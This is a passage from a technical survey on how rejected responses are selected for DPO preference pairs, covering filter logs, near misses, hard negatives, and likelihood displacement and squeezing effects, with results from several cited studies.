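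The gains over plain KTO look large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. The smallest Qwen model's score rose by 11.5% on the hard part of BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical programming tasks. The model solved 5.4% of that part's 148 problems before training, so the gain amounts to about one extra problem.

In agent tasks, where a model takes many actions in a row, the natural unit for a preference pair is a single step. Verma describes an agent that fills in web forms while a guardrail program marks each action as a pass or a fail. The pairing code groups actions from all attempts by page address, page content and goal. Within each group, an action that passed becomes the chosen response and one that failed becomes the rejected response. For example, the chosen response might set a ticket's priority to "High" and the rejected response might set it to "Low".

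Neither attempt has to finish the task, so step pairs can come from prompts that no attempt completed. They also avoid penalising the many sensible actions that a failed run usually contains, all of which become less likely when whole runs are paired. Verma reports that pairing whole runs lowers the success rate by about 6.5%. But step pairs need two attempts that reach exactly the same state, which becomes rarer as attempts grow longer and pages change. They also over-represent common states. If ten passing and ten failing actions share a page, they yield 100 pairs unless the developer caps the number.

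Sun and colleagues create the shared state deliberately. They take a partial solution that has already looked up the correct physical quantity and have the model continue it four times. The four candidates therefore share the same opening, which the loss ignores when both responses in a pair contain it. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes without pairs, using a critic model to pick out the usable steps of unresolved agent runs. Yamashita and colleagues also mention HiR, which changes the prompt instead. If a response follows three of five instructions, HiR rewrites the prompt to ask only for those three, so the response counts as a success.

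### What real datasets leave out

Published datasets differ most in which failures they exclude. In *Q-Reflector*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that looks at a phone screen before and after an action and decides whether the action helped. It writes the conditions it expects, a rationale and a yes-or-no verdict. For each recorded action, they sampled five responses from the model and sorted them by whether the verdict matched a human-checked label. Even the rejected response in a pair had to be complete and follow the output format, which earlier training stages had already taught. The two responses therefore differ in their verdict, and the policy cannot tell them apart by formatting errors. A similar rule would remove many of CRAFT's execution failures, which make up half of its discards.

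Guo and colleagues kept at most the first two rejected responses the model generated for each action, and dropped every action that didn't have both a correct and an incorrect response. Their 880 recorded actions gave only 559 pairs, so at least 321 actions supplied none. The labels cover only the verdict, so a response that reaches the right verdict through a poor rationale can still become the chosen response in a pair.

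Sun and colleagues exclude a different group, the nearly correct answers. Their answers are mostly numbers, which they score from 0 to 1 for accuracy. A solution can be chosen if it scores at least 0.9, uses the looked-up quantity, and gets at least 0.75 from a judge for its reasoning. For a single estimated value, a score of 0.9 means an error of about 3.3%. A solution can be rejected if it scores below 0.5 or gives no answer. Anything in between is left out of the pairs. This avoids punishing an answer that is off because of a rounding choice, but it also removes the wrong answers closest to being right. Each question supplies at most two pairs, and the rejected solutions alternate between wrong answers and missing ones to keep either kind from dominating the rejected examples.

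Training on these pairs after fine-tuning raised the average answer score by 0.033, 0.012 and 0.087 for models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The test had only 110 questions, and Sun and colleagues estimated the standard error of a score at about 0.048, so only the largest model's gain exceeds that error. They did not test a version that kept the middle group, so the effect of excluding it is unknown.

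TOUMAII accepts almost any failure that differs from the recorded call. Pötzsch and colleagues generated 9.65 million candidate pairs and kept 4.5 million. They removed the most pairs, 2.8 million, because the scoring could not distinguish the attempt from the recorded call. They also removed 1.65 million pairs with long free-text values in the chosen call, where a different wording might mean the same thing. Some pairs broke more than one rule. They also dropped rejected responses that matched a later chosen call in the same conversation, since such a response was early but not necessarily wrong.

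The kind of failure depended heavily on the model that produced it. The smallest model, with 350 million parameters, mostly failed by making no tool call, in up to 75% of its rejected responses. Larger models more often called the right function with a wrong value, in up to 50% of theirs. One rejected call used "USD" for a Bitcoin price where the tool's definition had "usd". A developer can therefore shift the mix of failures by choosing a different generator, without changing the filter. Pötzsch and colleagues warn that their check measures only agreement with the recorded call. They did not execute the rejected calls, and some may be valid alternatives.

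TOUMAII's pairs also contain no prompts for which the right response is to make no tool call, since every chosen response is a call. This gap affected the trained model. Pötzsch and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on four samples of up to 50,000 pairs, combining DPO with ordinary training on the chosen calls. Accuracy on realistic user requests rose from 76.5% to 77.6%. On requests that no available tool could serve, the rate at which the model correctly made no call fell from 76.0% to an average of 67.5%.

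## Which rejected samples make useful pairs?

A filter log records which check each discarded sample failed. One possible view is that samples that failed later checks make better rejected responses, because the policy can learn more from them. An answer in a broken format shows a mistake that the policy may already avoid most of the time, while an answer that failed only the last check contains a subtler mistake that the policy may still be making.

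Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would train the same model on pairs from one rejection stage at a time and on an equal number of pairs pooled from all stages. The closest experiments vary how many checks the rejected response passes, its reward model score, or which model wrote it, and their results conflict.

### Four properties that change together

Two discarded answers to the divisor problem differ in several ways at once. One lists the divisors but leaves out 360 and gets 23. The other stops before it reaches a number. The first is closer to correct, probably longer, probably more likely under the policy, and wrong in a different way. If pairs with the first answer train a better model, any of these four differences could be the reason.

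Closeness and likelihood are the easiest to confuse. Closeness doesn't depend on the policy. For a program, it might be the share of unit tests it passes. Likelihood is the probability that the policy or the reference model gives to the response, usually measured as the average log-probability per token so that long responses don't score lower just for being long. A policy that usually fails to add one to the exponents will give the answer 6 a very high probability, although 6 is far from 24. Some papers use "hard negative" for a nearly correct response, and others use it for one the model gives a high probability. In this report, it means a nearly correct response.

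### Near misses ranked by checks and rewards

Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, come closest to a stage test. They defined 23 constraints that a program can check, such as a fixed number of parentheses or a one-sentence summary at the end, and generated 48,000 prompts that each combine four to six of them. They sampled 64 responses per prompt, counted how many constraints each response met, and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on pairs selected by those counts. They kept the number of pairs and prompts the same as they varied the counts.

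Rejected responses that met more of the prompt's constraints produced worse models. In one comparison, each training prompt had four constraints and the chosen response met all of them. The trained model fully followed 79.2% of the prompts in IFEval, a public test of checkable instructions, when the rejected response met one constraint, 77.4% when it met two, and 74.1% when it met three. Prompts with five constraints showed the same decline. Pairing chosen responses that met three constraints with rejected responses that met none gave 79.0%, so the chosen response did not have to be perfect.

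These constraints all apply to a finished response and none blocks the others, so the number satisfied is not a rejection stage. Near misses were also at less of a disadvantage in another of the team's comparisons, which used the same number of pairs for both sampling methods but not for each level of closeness. In that comparison, pairing a response that met four constraints with one that met three gave 76.7% when the two were sampled independently and 79.6% when they shared an opening. Near misses may therefore help less per pair but still be useful, particularly when a pair isolates the point where the two responses diverge.

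Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied the reward of the rejected response over a much wider range. They took two Llama and two Mistral models, sampled 200 answers to each chat prompt, and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt they computed the mean reward $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, then picked seven answers: the lowest, the highest, and those nearest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of a better and a worse answer, and trained all four models on each, giving 84 trained models. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an automatic judge, for the datasets in which the chosen response is the highest-scoring answer.

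| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| Near $\mu-2\sigma$ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| Near $\mu-\sigma$ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Near $\mu$ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| Near $\mu+\sigma$ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| Near $\mu+2\sigma$ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

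The most useful rejected response is poor but not the worst available. Pairs that used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one reached the lowest training loss but produced weaker models, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. Choosing a rejected response that is too good hurts performance much more.

Using the worst answer as the rejected sample is mostly a problem when many answers are sampled. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 200 is on average about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, while the lowest of eight is only 1.4 below it. A developer who samples eight answers per prompt can therefore reject the worst one without going far into the tail. Xiao and colleagues rely on the same effect when they recommend using the highest of all 200 samples as the chosen answer and the lowest of five random samples as the rejected one.

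The poor results from pairs with nearly equal rewards apply less well to verifiers. A reward model may rank two such chat answers the wrong way round. A program that fails one unit test in twenty is nearly correct, but its failing label is right unless the test is faulty.

### Plausible wrong solutions in mathematics

Two studies of mathematical reasoning favour hard negatives. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a separate model to write convincing wrong solutions. They ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reversed reward:

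$$r=\begin{cases}1+\lambda_r\,r_{\mathrm{rm}}+\lambda_c\,r_{\mathrm{cot}} & \text{if the format is right and the answer is wrong,}\\ \lambda_c\,r_{\mathrm{cot}} & \text{if the format and the answer are both right,}\\ -1 & \text{if the format is broken.}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{rm}}$ is a reward model's score for the solution, $r_{\mathrm{cot}}$ is a judge model's score for the reasoning, and the two $\lambda$ values are weights. The penalty for a broken format matters because the easiest way to get a solution marked wrong is to leave out the answer.

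They then took three models that had already undergone reinforcement learning and trained each with DPO. The chosen responses were the model's own correct answers. The rejected ones were either ordinary wrong answers from rejection sampling or the generator's plausible ones. The table gives the mean of seven benchmark scores. (The paper's own averages are lower because they divide the seven scores by eight, and its headline gain of 2.03% does not follow from its results table.)

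| Model | After reinforcement learning | Then DPO, ordinary wrong answers | Then DPO, plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Training on plausible wrong answers gave better results than training on ordinary ones in every comparison, mostly because the ordinary ones made the models worse. Plausible wrong answers added 0.3 to 0.6 points over reinforcement learning alone, and the largest Qwen model got worse on three of the seven benchmarks. After training on ordinary wrong answers, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 21.2% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question. This is below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the training may have damaged how the model presents its answers as well as its reasoning.

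An ablation by Di and colleagues fits the view that format failures make poor rejected responses. When they removed the format score from the generator's reward and trained the original 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting pairs, it averaged 31.5 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 33.3 before training and 34.5 with the full method. They explain that without this score the generator can learn to break the format, but the paper does not report how many of the new responses had a broken format.

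The plausible answers also differ from ordinary failures in ways other than plausibility. A specially trained generator wrote them, so they come from a different source and may differ in likelihood. An automatic annotator found mostly false facts and misapplied theorems in the plausible answers, and mostly faulty reasoning steps in the ordinary ones. The claim that plausible answers resemble correct ones is based on the same reward model that the generator was trained against, so it is weak evidence of their quality.

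Hard negatives can also come from an existing pool. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, started with about 600,000 solutions and removed:

1. empty, truncated or nonsensical outputs, which left about 520,000;
2. correct solutions with almost no detectable flaw, which left about 380,000;
3. solutions that were completely off track, which left about 280,000.

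They built about 10,000 pairs from the rest, using rejected solutions with moderate "wrongness" scores, between 0.3 and 0.7. The score is a weighted sum of six error measures, including errors in the final answer, contradictions between steps, and missing steps.

In the paper's example of such a solution, John buys four notebooks at $3 each, gets 10% off, and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution correctly calculates the discounted total of $10.80, but then subtracts the original $12 from $20 to get $8. The wrong final answer adds 0.25 to the score and the contradiction adds 0.08. The four remaining terms are small and bring the total to 0.37, which is within the selected range.

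Three 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 were then trained either on these pairs or on random pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Training on the selected pairs gave scores 2.4 to 3.0 points higher on MATH and 1.6 to 3.0 points higher on GSM8K than training on random pairs. Random pairs lowered every model's MATH score by about one point, while the selected pairs raised it by 1.5 to 1.9 points.

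The experiment does not show that hard negatives alone produced the gain, because only the selected pairs carried individual weights and the second filtering step also changed which correct solutions were available as chosen responses. Lu and colleagues select wrong solutions in which the model has high confidence, but their weighting formula gives more weight to solutions with low confidence and low likelihood.

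A small example shows how near misses could help in one study and hurt in another. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, consider the task of returning the largest number in a list. One wrong program returns the smallest number. Another returns the largest number or zero, whichever is greater, so it fails only when every number is negative. Two features describe each program: whether it selects the maximum (1) or the minimum (−1), and whether it adds the floor at zero (1) or not (0).

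| Program | Features | Correct program minus this one |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | (1, 0) | |
| Returns the smallest number | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Returns the largest number or zero | (1, 1) | (0, −1) |

The last column gives the direction of the policy's first update in a simplified model of DPO. The distant failure makes the policy more likely to select the maximum. The near miss doesn't affect that tendency, but it discourages the floor at zero. The pair with the distant failure is therefore more useful while the policy still mixes up maximum and minimum, and the pair with the near miss is more useful once the policy reliably selects the maximum. In this model, the best rejected response depends on what the policy already does well.

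### Likelihood under the reference model

Cai and colleagues tested the belief that a model learns most from its own failures. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on correct programs written by GPT-4o. They then trained each model with DPO on 24,248 new prompts. GPT-4o again wrote the chosen program, and the rejected program had to fail at least one unit test. They varied only which model wrote the rejected program. The table shows the average success rate on 5,000 unseen problems, with four attempts at each.

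| Trained model | Before DPO | Further training on chosen programs only | DPO, rejects from the model itself | DPO, rejects from its original version | DPO, rejects from the best smaller Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 67.5 |

Using the model's own current failures as rejected samples gave the lowest DPO score at every size and made the two smallest models worse than they were before DPO. Every smaller Qwen model the team tried supplied better rejected programs than the trained model did. Generating those programs took an estimated 0.9% to 50% of the compute needed to sample from the original model of the same size.

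A smaller model's failures differ from a larger model's in many ways, including length. The smallest Qwen model wrote 467 tokens per rejected program, while the others wrote between 240 and 305. So Cai and colleagues ran another experiment on the 14-billion-parameter model to isolate the effect of likelihood. Five source models each wrote eight programs per prompt. From each set, they picked one program that the reference model found unlikely, one at random and one that it found likely. They kept the 20,136 prompts for which all three programs ran to completion, passed the same fraction of unit tests and differed in length by at most 32 tokens.

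| Source of the rejected programs | Unlikely | Random | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 63.3 | 63.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 63.1 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.1 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B (original version) | 59.9 | 59.4 | 59.5 |

Unlikely programs beat likely ones for all five sources, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. The programs were matched on test results and length, so neither closeness (as measured by the tests) nor length explains the difference. The kind of error could still explain it, because two programs can fail the same number of tests for different reasons.

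However, likelihood explains only a small part of the advantage of smaller models. The unlikely programs from the 14B source and the random programs from the 3B source had the same average log-probability per token, −0.363. Training on the 14B programs gave 59.9% and training on the 3B programs gave 62.9%, so something else about the source accounts for the three-point difference.

Further controls show that some of the benefit depends little on the specific mistake. For the 14B model, wrong programs on their own prompts gave 62.6%. Moving them to unrelated prompts gave 62.0%, and shuffling the tokens of those programs gave 61.7%. Meaningless text of the same length as the rejected programs gave 60.9%, no better than training on the chosen programs alone. If meaningless text stands in for the earliest kind of failure, this result suggests that such failures add almost nothing. A program that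 crashes on a misspelled name still looks like code, though, and may help much more.

These results show that the policy's own near misses don't always make the best rejected responses, but not that a developer should discard a filter log and sample from a smaller model. GPT-4o wrote every chosen program, so rejecting the policy's own programs may also have penalised its style. A filter log usually avoids this problem because both halves of a pair come from the same policy. Nobody has repeated the matched experiment with chosen responses from the policy itself.

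The advantage is also less regular in mathematics, where DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chosen solutions. The 14B model scored 84.6% on MATH-500 when trained with rejected solutions from a 3B Llama model, compared with 80.9% when trained with its own. The 72B model scored about the same with its own rejected solutions (91.8%) as with those from the smallest Llama model (91.7%).

*AudioLens* (2026), which trains audio-language models to group speech recordings, does the opposite of what worked for Cai and colleagues. It prioritizes wrong answers whose probability under the initial model is nearly as high as the correct answer's, or higher. The argument for this is that the model will actually make these mistakes, while lowering the probability of an answer it would almost never give can't directly prevent many errors.

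### Length and kind of error

If rejected answers are usually shorter than chosen ones, a policy can reduce the DPO loss by favoring longer answers, whether or not they are correct. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese model trained on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Its developers dropped every pair in which one final answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This removes the largest length differences, but the chosen answers could still be consistently somewhat longer, so developers should also check whether the chosen answer is longer in about half of the pairs.

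The kind of error in a rejected answer can determine its length. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) concerns models that extract lists of items from text. An omission makes the list shorter, a false item makes it longer, and a replacement leaves the number of items about the same. The training set uses fixed proportions of the three so that length does not indicate which list is correct. When no available wrong answer contains the required error, a program creates it by removing, adding or replacing a few items.

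Developers disagree about whether to keep crude failures. Guo and colleagues excluded malformed and truncated responses from their phone-screen data. The pipeline in *DharmaOCR* (2026), which reads text from scanned documents, deliberately keeps degenerate text among the rejected responses, unless the same response is the chosen one in another pair. It also drops pairs in which both responses are poor. Both choices may be right, because training on format errors does little for a policy that already follows the format, but training against endless repetition is clearly useful for a text reader that sometimes produces it. How often the current policy makes an error is therefore a better guide to whether to keep examples of it than how early the filter catches it.

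Changing which model generates the rejected responses also changes the kind of error. For example, the smallest generator in the data from Pötzsch and colleagues produced responses with missing calls. An experiment that compares small and large generators without matching the kind of error therefore partly compares early failures with late ones.

### Does the chosen response matter more?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen response largely determines the result and that the rejected one matters much less. Their main theorem describes the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the chosen response comes from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected one, independently, from $\pi_l$. For two responses $a$ and $b$, the data then contain "$a$ beats $b$" with probability $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$ and the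 reverse with probability $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The share of comparisons that $a$ wins is

$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)+\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the reward. Putting that reward into the formula for the best policy gives the theorem:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

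Pan and colleagues point out that if two rejected distributions differ only where $\pi_w$ is small, the ratio there is small in both cases, so training produces nearly the same policy. They also note that if $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the trained policy is exactly as good as the chosen responses.

Both distributions enter the theorem with the same exponent, so the theorem alone does not make the chosen side more important. At the common setting of $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 10, and doubling a response's probability under $\pi_l$ divides its weight by 1,024. The chosen side matters more only if the rejected distributions happen to agree wherever chosen responses are common.

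Its assumptions also fit filtered data poorly. Random pairing within a prompt satisfies independence, but pairing the best and worst of one group or giving both responses the same opening does not. The formula also requires $\pi_l$ to be positive wherever $\pi_w$ is. A strict verifier never puts the same response on both sides, so the ratio is infinite for every accepted response. Finally, the derivation assumes the policy can take any distribution, but a real network's responses share parameters, so training on one response changes the probability of others.

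The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to sort five responses per prompt into quality tiers, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations, and averaged three runs. They tested this on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat prompts. When the rejected response was always the worst one, raising the chosen response from the second-lowest tier to the best increased the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen response was always the best one, changing the rejected response moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5. In another test with identical chosen responses, widening the reward gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

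On GSM8K, however, the chosen and rejected responses mattered equally, with scores spanning a 1.8-point range when either was varied. The rejected side had a larger effect in the code experiments by Cai and colleagues. Their 14B model scored between 58.2% and 62.6% depending on which rejected programs were paired with the same chosen ones, while further training on the chosen programs alone added only 0.7 points.

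The difference probably depends on how much the models could still learn from the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues' model had not trained on responses as good as the best tier, so it gained a lot from imitating them. Cai and colleagues' models had already trained on 75,752 programs from GPT-4o. In a filter pipeline, the policy often writes the accepted samples, and they have all passed the same checks, so the chosen responses vary less in quality and the choice of rejected response may matter relatively more. Better chosen responses are still worth getting where possible, for instance by sampling more answers to hard prompts.

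### Random selection as a baseline

Choosing pairs at random takes less effort than selecting them carefully and often works just as well. Pan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pairing the best of several answers with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. Xiao and colleagues found something similar with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where any rejected response from $\mu-2\sigma$ to $\mu$ gave about 48%.

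Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a more elaborate method called active preference learning. It picks the prompts on which the policy's answers are most uncertain, then the pairs whose implied rewards differ most, and sends only those to a judge for labelling. They used online DPO to train four models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Active selection brought no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

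Gemma-2B, an older small model, was the exception. On the harmlessness task with one of the judges, random selection lowered the model's average on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 across runs, because some runs collapsed. Active selection was more stable and left the average unchanged, but it did not produce better win rates.

This finding is consistent with the gains that Lu and colleagues got over random pairs. Oh and colleagues drew fresh samples from the current policy and chose which pairs to label, so even a random pair was relevant to that policy. Lu and colleagues started from an old pool of outputs from a larger model, some of them empty, truncated or nonsensical. Removing those outputs, which requires no measure of difficulty, may account for much of their gain. A fair baseline for any selection method on a filter log is therefore random pairing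 after basic cleaning, with chosen and rejected samples of similar length.

The missing test of filtering stages would use the same baseline. Every training set would contain the same prompts, chosen responses and number of pairs. The rejected responses would come from execution failures, incomplete outputs, judge rejections or a random mixture of the three. Each prompt would need at least one accepted sample and one rejected sample from every stage. At CRAFT's overall rates, about 49% of prompts with eight samples would qualify if all prompts were equally hard, and probably fewer in practice. The test should also include a model trained only on the chosen responses, to show whether a difference between stages arises because one kind of failure helps or because another does harm.

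## What happens to probabilities when a model learns to avoid a response?

Several models in these comparisons scored lower after DPO than before it. One possible reason is that lowering the probability of a rejected response can also lower the probability of good ones. Probabilities sum to one, so the probability removed from the rejected response must go to other responses, and the DPO loss does not control which ones.

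### The gradient of the DPO loss

Let $u=\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)$ be the gap between the two implied rewards, so that the loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(u)$. The derivative of that expression with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's own log-probabilities change with the weights, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big].$$

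Training moves the weights against this gradient, which pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal strength. (The appendix of Rafailov and colleagues prints the two rewards inside the sigmoid in the opposite order.)

The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall while both responses become less probable. If the chosen response becomes ten times less probable and the rejected one a thousand times less probable, the loss at $\beta=0.1$ drops from 0.69 to 0.49. It would drop by the same amount if the chosen response became ten times more probable and the rejected one ten times less probable.

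Training initially pushes down a rejected response that the policy would almost never produce as strongly as one it produces often, because the implied reward depends only on how much the response's probability has changed relative to the reference model.

### One step on three responses

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses three whole responses instead of tokens: a correct one with probability 0.10, a discarded one with 0.05, and some other response with 0.85.

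The first case is a gradient step that only lowers $\log p_l$, the log-probability of the discarded response. The derivative of $\log p_l$ is $1-p_l$ with respect to the discarded response's own logit and $-p_i$ with respect to any other logit. A step of size one therefore lowers the discarded response's logit by 0.95, and raises the correct response's logit by 0.10 and the dominant response's by 0.85. The correct response loses about half its probability because the dominant response's logit rises much more.

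| | Correct | Discarded | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.850 |
| Lower the discarded response only | 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.939 |
| Paired step, independent logits | 0.238 | 0.016 | 0.745 |
| Paired step, one shared parameter | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.981 |

For a small step of this kind, a response other than the discarded one gains probability only if its current probability is above $\sum_j p_j^2-p_l$, which is 0.685 here. If all responses were equally probable, this threshold would be zero and every other response would gain. The threshold is higher when one response dominates or when the discarded response is less probable. If the discarded response were the one with probability 0.85, the same step would raise the probability of the correct response from 0.100 to 0.124.

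If the logits are independent, a paired step always raises the correct response's probability too. The correct and discarded responses' log-probabilities come from the same softmax, so the $-p_i$ terms in their gradients cancel when one is subtracted from the other. This leaves $+1$ on the correct response's logit, $-1$ on the discarded one's and $0$ on the third.

The logits in a neural network are not independent, because the same weights affect many of them. In the extreme case, training can change only one number, and raising it by one changes the logits of the correct, discarded and third responses by $-1$, $-2$ and $+1$. The paired gradient is $-1-(-2)=+1$, so the training step raises that number. If it rises by one, the correct response goes from twice as probable as the discarded one to 5.4 times as probable, which lowers the loss, but it loses more than four fifths of its probability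 to the third response. Training a real network changes both kinds of parameter at once, and the result depends on which effect is larger.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the preference loss also falls. Earlier researchers had reported the effect and attributed it to long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity. The team removed most of these possible causes by training on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement and had one-token chosen and rejected responses. Before this training, they used ordinary fine-tuning to teach each model to give the chosen token.

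| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, with other capitals or spacing |

Each figure is the largest fall in probability during training, averaged over ten prompts. The drop in the last row is the biggest but does no harm, because the probability moved to other ways of writing "yes". In the other rows, some of the lost probability moved to the opposite answer.

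The explanation resembles the example with one shared parameter. A model stores a vector for each token and computes another vector, the hidden state, for the text so far. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector and the hidden state. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. The vectors for "No" and "Never" probably have a lot in common, and the subtraction removes what they share. The remaining difference can point towards the vector for "Yes", in which case the step raises the logit of "Yes".

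For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

To test whether a higher score predicts more displacement, the team sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of the chosen responses fell further in sets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring set. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

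The score also depends on length. More than 99% of the inner products between hidden states in Llama-3-8B were positive. If they all had the same positive value $\kappa$, the score for a preferred response of $n_w$ tokens and a rejected response of $n_l$ tokens would be $\kappa\,n_w(n_l-n_w)$, which is positive exactly when the rejected response is longer. In the real data, the rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs.

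Displacement was most harmful in a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from the model being trained, and labelled refusals as better than compliant answers. DPO on these pairs was meant to increase refusals, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model had picked the better one. Training lowered the probability of the rejected refusal, which also lowered the probability of the preferred one. Since the answers came from the model itself, the experiment shows that displacement can occur even with on-policy data.

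### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied the one-sided step in the second row of the three-response table. They proved that, in a simple softmax classifier, pushing an option down always lowers its probability and always raises the probability of the most probable remaining option. They call this shift towards the most probable remaining option the squeezing effect. It tends to be stronger when the distribution is concentrated and when the option being pushed down is improbable. In a test with 50 options, they pushed down one with a probability of about 0.00001. The top option gained, and three others that had been fairly likely lost heavily.

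Ren and Sutherland then ran DPO on Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from existing preference datasets. The log-probabilities of the chosen responses, the rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences all fell. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the policy's most likely token at every position in each chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Together, these tokens do not necessarily form a good or even grammatical answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

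*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) points out that the squeezing terms in DPO's paired steps cancel within a single softmax but not across whole responses. Once the chosen and rejected texts differ, each later token has its own context and its own softmax, so the downward pushes are no longer offset by upward ones. Ren tested this on a tiny model that predicts each token from the one before, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens and random sequences of equal length as the chosen and rejected responses. Training on the chosen sequences alone made the predictions flatter, while adding equally strong pushes against the rejected sequences made them more peaked.

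Displacement from similarity and squeezing from improbable tokens are different mechanisms, although they can occur in the same run.

### How much does it matter?

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that the chosen response's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected one's falls throughout. A short training run may therefore end before the decline appears. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the fall to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses, so a response can lose most of its probability while most of its tokens hardly change.

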